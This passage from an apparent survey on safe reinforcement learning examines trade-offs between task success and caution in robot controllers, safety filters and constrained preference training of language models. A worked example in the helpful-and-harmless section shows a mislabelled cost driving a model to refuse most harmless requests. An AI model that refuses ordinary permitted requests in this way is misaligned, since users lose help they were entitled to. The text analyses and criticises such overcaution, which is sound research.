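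TAIL-Safe's results suggest that a classifier trained on failures can warn earlier. This works only if the designer can collect failures safely and those failures resemble the ones the robot will meet. Ahmed and Begum's method became unreliable when objects lay more than 5 centimetres from their usual positions, which was the limit of its training data.

A reward model can be checked against answers whose quality someone has established independently. A few of these are enough to expose a large fault, such as answers that double in length, but ruling out smaller faults takes many more. Afrin and Shihab derived a guarantee that limits how far a chosen answer can be overrated. They had 80 pairs of checked answers and estimated that the guarantee would need about 100,000 to be informative.

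Khan and Šiljak recommend a less demanding test, which checks whether the members can detect the relevant danger at all. The designer confirms that the inputs contain evidence of the danger, then removes that evidence and sees whether the predictions change. For the block on the table, copying a single frame over the earlier ones was enough to reveal the blind spot, and a designer could run that test before the robot reached a slippery floor.

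## How much task success caution costs

An agent that acts on a warning slows down, hands over control or stops, and any of these can lower task success. The loss varies widely. In SafeLife, penalties heavy enough to prevent most side effects often left agents doing almost nothing, but Hoel and colleagues eliminated their truck's last collisions while adding less than 2 seconds to its crossing time.

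### Measuring the trade-off

Researchers measure how much task success an agent loses to caution by running it at several levels of caution and plotting task success against harm, with one point for each level. A single point per method can mislead, because a method may look safe only because its designer set it more cautiously. A curve for each method lets a designer compare the methods' task success at the same level of harm. A method can also do well at one level of caution and badly at another, as CAPS did when its cost limits were tightened.

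Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026), in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, reduce the trade-off to one number. Their algorithm, SafeQIL, learns from 40 human demonstrations of a simulated robot task. It observes rewards but not costs, and nobody tells it which rules the demonstrators were following, so it lowers the estimated value of states unlike those in the demonstrations. For comparison, they trained an unrestricted agent with soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm, and calculated

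ratio = percentage fall in cost ÷ percentage fall in reward.

When the task was to reach a series of goals, the unrestricted agent had a reward of 27.47 and a cost of 49.15, while SafeQIL had a reward of 5.27 and a cost of 34.22. SafeQIL's cost was 30.4% lower and its reward 80.8% lower, so the ratio of cost reduction to reward reduction was 0.38.

A robot that stood still in a safe place would do better on this measure. It would earn no reward and incur no cost, so both would fall by 100% and the ratio would be 1. Something similar happened when Papadopoulos and Vouros removed the part of SafeQIL that trains its value estimates on the demonstrations. The agent's reward dropped to −3.71 and its cost to 8.41, and they say it collapsed into avoiding risk. Its ratio works out to 0.73, almost twice that of the full method.

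A designer could match SafeQIL's average cost by running the unrestricted agent in a random 70% of episodes and leaving the robot switched off in the rest. The average reward would be about 19, compared with SafeQIL's 5.27. A ratio below 1 therefore means that a method did worse, on average, than this kind of random switching. Random switching leaves 70% of episodes as dangerous as before, so it would not help against a catastrophe. The human demonstrators earned 11.39 with zero cost, a ratio of 1.71, so the task allows much better compromises than SafeQIL found.

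The table compares SafeQIL with SAC-GAIL, which only imitates the demonstrations, and VICRL, which tries to infer the hidden rules.

| Task | SafeQIL | SAC-GAIL | VICRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching goals | 0.38 | 0.12 | cost rose |
| Circling | 1.71 | 1.14 | 1.78 |
| Pressing buttons | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.51 |
| Pushing a box | 0.54 | 1.30 | 0.11 |

All three methods beat the coin toss at circling, but none did at reaching goals or pressing buttons. The ranking also depends on how the ratio treats variation between training runs. Papadopoulos and Vouros calculated a pessimistic version that raises each cost and lowers each reward by one standard deviation. On the button task, this version puts SafeQIL ahead of SAC-GAIL, 0.39 to 0.34.

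Percentage falls in reward become unstable when the unrestricted agent earns little. Its reward for pushing a box was 1.50, so VICRL's −9.05 counts as a fall of 703%. The ratio is also meaningless when caution raises reward, because the fall is then negative.

### A wrapper with six levels of caution

Caution did raise reward in several experiments by Malaniya, Bolychev and Osinenko (2026), in *A Universal Policy Wrapper With Guarantees*. Their wrapper combines a trained task policy with a fallback policy that reliably brings the system to a goal, though perhaps slowly. It needs no further training and no model of the world. It uses the task policy's own estimate of future reward from the current state, and keeps a record that starts at the first estimate. At each step t, it applies these rules in order:

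1. If the system is already at the goal, the fallback policy acts.
2. If the estimate exceeds the record by at least a set margin, the task policy acts and the estimate becomes the new record.
3. Otherwise, the task policy still acts with probability qᵗ, where q is a number below 1.
4. In all other cases, the fallback policy acts.

The estimate has an upper limit, so it can exceed the record by the margin only a finite number of times, and the probabilities qᵗ have a finite sum. The fallback policy therefore eventually takes over for good, and Malaniya and colleagues proved that the combination reaches the goal with at least the probability guaranteed for the fallback policy. But the takeover may come long after the task should have ended. In one test, the task was to swing a pendulum upright in 200 steps, and the margin was about 0.0155. With that margin, an estimate that starts at −100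 and cannot exceed zero could beat the record about 6,450 times.

The six settings differ mainly in q. The most cautious, "conservative", omits the third rule. After 50 steps on the pendulum, the third rule lets the task policy act 8% of the time at the "guarded" setting (q = 0.95) and 67% of the time at the "balanced" setting (q = 0.992). Malaniya and colleagues ran each setting 100 times with a weak task policy, saved at a point in training when its return was low, and 100 times with a strong one. Returns closer to zero are better.

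| Setting | Weak policy: return | Weak policy: reached goal | Strong policy: return | Strong policy: reached goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fallback policy only | −373 | 100% | −373 | 100% |
| Conservative | −372 | 100% | −215 | 100% |
| Guarded | −376 | 100% | −203 | 100% |
| Moderate | −527 | 99% | −215 | 100% |
| Balanced | −675 | 72% | −220 | 100% |
| High | −889 | 12% | −274 | 92% |
| Almost open | −1,051 | 2% | −306 | 84% |
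| Task policy only | −1,096 | 0% | −341 | 77% |

With the weak policy, caution did not reduce task success, because relying less on the fallback policy made both results worse. With the strong policy, every setting earned more reward than the fallback policy alone, and all settings up to "balanced" reached the goal every time. The combination also earned more than the strong policy alone, probably because the strong policy usually did well and the fallback policy recovered many of the runs in which it did not.

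The same pattern appeared across all four simulated tasks, each tested in six settings, for a total of 24 comparisons. With weak policies, the wrapper earned significantly more than the fallback policy alone in one comparison and significantly less in 15. With intermediate policies, it earned significantly more in 11 and significantly less in nine. With strong policies, it earned significantly more in 23 and significantly less in none. How much task success caution sacrifices therefore depends on how good the unrestricted policy is. Jones and colleagues' laboratory arm fits this pattern, since switching controllers raised its success at lifting by 13 percentage points with five networks but by only 3 with ten, which did better than five without switching.

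Even with a strong policy, the most cautious setting earned significantly less reward than the policy alone on one of the four tasks, in which a robot can intercept a moving treasure on the way to its goal. That task also shows why a designer should measure reward and task success separately. The return was about 34 at both the "balanced" and "high" settings, but the share of runs that ended at the goal fell from 98% to 6%, presumably because a robot that ends just outside its goal loses very little reward.

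Malaniya and colleagues recommend the "guarded" setting, which reached the goal in every run on every task, regardless of the task policy's quality. But they warn that reaching a goal doesn't mean staying safe. The wrapper cannot detect collisions or other broken constraints, so these results show how caution affects task success, but not how much harm it prevents.

### What a safety check rules out

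An older theorem gives another reason why the amount of task success lost to caution varies. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021) trained a task policy under a check that compares its proposed action with the fallback policy's action. If the proposed action would raise the estimated risk of failure by more than a threshold η, the fallback policy takes over. The learner treats this as the end of the run and receives a penalty of size m. After training, the task policy runs without the check.

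They proved that its return falls short of the best policy's by at most

(m + 1/(1 − γ))P + ε,

where rewards lie between 0 and 1, γ is the discount factor, and ε is how far training falls short of the best result on the penalised task. P is the probability that the check would override the best policy at some point, with early interventions counting more. With γ at 0.99, the largest possible return is 100. If m is 1 and P is 1%, the first term is about 1, so safety costs roughly 1% of the maximum. If P is 50%, the term is about 50. Caution is cheap when the best way to do the task rarely involves an action that the check forbids. When the best policy is perfectly safe and the check estimates risk exactly, P can be zero.

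The penalty also affects safety, because removing the check after training raises the risk of failure by at most ε/m. With P at 1%, increasing m from 1 to 10 cuts this limit to a tenth if ε stays the same, while the first term of the reward bound rises only from 1.01 to 1.10. In practice, ε may not stay the same, because very large penalties make the learner's estimates noisy.

Wagener and colleagues varied the penalty on a simulated two-legged runner that had to keep part of its body within a range of heights. As the penalty grew, the trained policy received less reward and became safer. Any penalty above zero was enough to produce a safe policy when the check planned 16 steps ahead, but the penalty had to be fairly large when the check looked only one step ahead.

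They suspect that the short-sighted check sometimes left the agent with no permitted action. The learner can then gain by moving to a state where the check will override whatever it does next. If the move earns a reward of 1, it is worthwhile when the penalty for being overridden is below 1/γ, or about 1.01. If the override comes 100 steps after the reward, discounting raises that threshold to about 2.7. A check that always leaves a safe action avoids this problem and allows a lighter penalty.

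Later filters let an operator change the level of caution without retraining. *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) describes a filter whose input is an image of the situation to avoid, such as objects in the wrong part of a table. A network predicts how closely the robot's view will come to resemble the image, even if the robot acts as well as it can to avoid that situation. If the prediction crosses a threshold, a fallback policy takes over. The operator sets the threshold using pairs of images labelled as similar or different.

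A simulation experiment used three sets of labels to keep a car at least 0.3, 0.4 or 0.5 metres from a chosen position. The car's closest distances averaged 0.38, 0.48 and 0.57 metres, so the labels worked as intended on average. But the fallback policy let the car into the forbidden region from 9%, 12% and 8% of the starting points that should have been safe.

The car drives in a square of 3 by 3 metres, and circles of these sizes cover about 3%, 6% and 9% of it. The car loses more than this area, because it cannot slow down and needs 0.8 metres to turn, so it must also avoid some states outside the circle. How much this matters depends on where the car has to go. It must take a detour to reach a goal on the other side of the square, and it cannot reach a goal inside the circle at all.

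Agrawal and colleagues also tested a physical arm that swept small objects across a table. They set the threshold to miss at most 10% or 1% of situations that count as failures, and replayed 15 sweeps at each setting. The stricter 1% setting intervened earlier and left more space around the forbidden region. They did not report how much of the sweeping the arm completed at each setting, so the experiment doesn't show whether the stricter setting reduced task success.

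### Helpful and harmless answers

For a language model, the reward usually measures how helpful an answer is and the cost measures how harmful it is. Wei, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Efficient Direct Primal-Dual Optimization for Constrained Preference Learning*, start from a strict rule that no answer the model might give may have a cost above zero. They explain that this is hard to achieve with a neural network, because it covers every possible answer. Like many others, they therefore limit the average cost:

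maximise E[r] − β × (divergence from the original model), subject to E[c] ≤ 0,

where r is the reward for an answer, c is its cost and β sets how strongly training keeps the model close to its original behaviour. Unlike the costs in robot tasks, these can be negative, so nine answers with a cost of −1 can make up for one with a cost of 9.

For a penalty weight λ, the best policy gives each answer a probability proportional to

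original probability × e^((r − λc)/β).

Lowering the cost limit raises λ, which makes the model favour low-cost answers more strongly. The effect on harmless requests depends on how accurate the costs are. Suppose half the requests are dangerous and half are harmless, such as how to kill a frozen computer program. The model originally answers half of the time and refuses the other half. An answer scores 2 for helpfulness and a refusal scores 0. A refusal has a cost of −1 and a dangerous answer has a cost of 3. The harmless answer should also have a cost of −1, but it is wrongly given a cost of 1 because it contains the word "kill". With β at 1, the results are as follows.

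| Penalty weight λ | Average cost | Harmless requests answered | Dangerous requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.64 | 88% | 88% |
| 0.5 | 0.73 | 73% | 50% |
| 0.83 | 0 | 58% | 21% |
| 1.5 | −0.70 | 27% | 2% |

At a limit of zero, the model refuses 42% of harmless requests and still answers 21% of dangerous ones. A tighter limit nearly eliminates dangerous answers, but the model then refuses almost three-quarters of harmless requests.

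Correcting the mistaken cost removes this conflict. The model then answers 88% of harmless requests at every λ, since answering them has the same cost as refusing them. But the harmless answers also lower the average cost, so a limit of zero now allows the model to answer half of the dangerous requests. The designer therefore also has to lower the limit. With λ at 1.5, the average cost is −0.96, and the model answers 88% of harmless requests and 2% of dangerous ones.

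Wei and colleagues first train a policy for helpfulness alone, then use it and people's judgements about which of two answers is more harmful to train a second policy. This avoids training a separate network to estimate cost. They report a strong trade-off between reward and cost on three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Their proofs show how errors in learning people's preferences affect the final policy. Mistaken judgements can still have the same effect as the mistaken cost in the example.

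A test of a language model's caution should therefore report the share of dangerous requests the model answers and the share of harmless ones it refuses. If the test reported only the first, a model that refused everything would get a perfect score, much as the robot that stood still scored well on the ratio.

### When to abstain and when to commit

A refusal is a form of abstention, and a short calculation shows when abstaining pays. Suppose acting earns g if it goes well and loses H if it does harm, while abstaining earns a. If p is the probability of harm, acting is better on average when

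p < (g − a)/(g + H).

If success gains 1 (g), harm loses 99 (H) and abstaining loses nothing (a = 0), the agent should act only when the risk of harm is below 1%. If abstaining loses 1, for example through delay, the threshold rises to 2%. If H is only 4, the two thresholds are 20% and 40%.

The agent can estimate p only from cases that resemble the current one. Suppose situations fall into N kinds that the agent can recognise, and within each kind, acting is either always safe or always harmful. The agent asks a person the first time it meets each kind and remembers the answer. Compared with an agent that knew all the answers from the start, it loses at most N times the reward lost by asking one question. If there are 50 kinds and each question loses 1 unit of reward, the total loss is at most 50. That is at most 0.005 per decision after 10,000 decisions, and the average keeps shrinking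 as the agent makes more.

If every situation is of a new kind, earlier answers don't help. Suppose each new kind is equally likely to be safe or harmful, and that acting earns g = 1 when safe and loses H = 99 when harmful, while abstaining earns a = 0. Acting then loses 49 on average, while an agent that knew which situations were safe would act only in those and average 0.5. Without help, every learner averages at least 0.5 less per decision than that agent, however long it trains. Asking a person each time prevents the harm, but the learner has to keep asking for as long as it operates.

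Most real tasks lie between these cases. Ten features with five possible values each describe almost 10 million situations, too many for the agent to ask about one by one. It has to assume that similar situations carry similar risks. Wendl and colleagues' proofs rely on this kind of assumption, since they require the environment to change smoothly. This kind of assumption would have failed on Khan and Šiljak's slippery floor, which looked the same as a safe one.

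An agent learns even more slowly when an action causes harm only occasionally, because one harmless result is weak evidence that the action is safe. The agent needs 299 harmless trials in a row to be 95% confident that the risk is below 1%, and about 3 million to be equally confident that it is below one in a million. For severe harms, the agent may have to rely on a fallback policy or a person for longer than the task is worth.

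### Hard limits and excessive caution

The argument for treating harm as a hard limit is that no amount of task success makes up for some losses. A penalty weight always sets a rate at which reward can offset harm. If a death counts as 10,000 units of harm and λ is 1, a policy may accept one death for 10,001 points of reward. An average limit has a similar weakness because harmless answers can offset harmful ones, as in the example with dangerous requests. Wei and colleagues adopted an average limit because the strict rule was too difficult to train for, but that difficulty doesn't show that people should want an average limit.

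Others regard excessive caution as a failure in itself. Papadopoulos and Vouros object to methods that score a whole run by multiplying the probabilities that each step is safe. If each step in a run of 100 has a 99% probability of being safe, the run scores only 37%, and a single doubtful step can rule it out. Their algorithm evaluates steps separately so that the agent can learn to recover from a doubtful one. Wagener and colleagues similarly object to checks that forbid any action above a fixed level of risk. In a state where the fallback policy will probably fail too, such a check blocks every action without making the agent safer. Their check compares the proposed action with the fallback policy's, so it lets the task policy act in such a state.

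Much of the disagreement is about whether abstaining is harmless. A robot in an empty room can usually stop without causing harm, so a hard limit on risk only delays its task. But if a patient has a 10% chance of dying without treatment and a 4% chance with it, a 1% limit on the risk from treatment would forbid the better option. If the limit covered deaths from any cause, neither option would satisfy it.

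A hard limit therefore needs a second rule for when every option breaks it. In CAPS, the selector then takes the action with the lowest estimated cost. For the patient, that would mean treatment, as long as the cost estimate included the harm of doing nothing.
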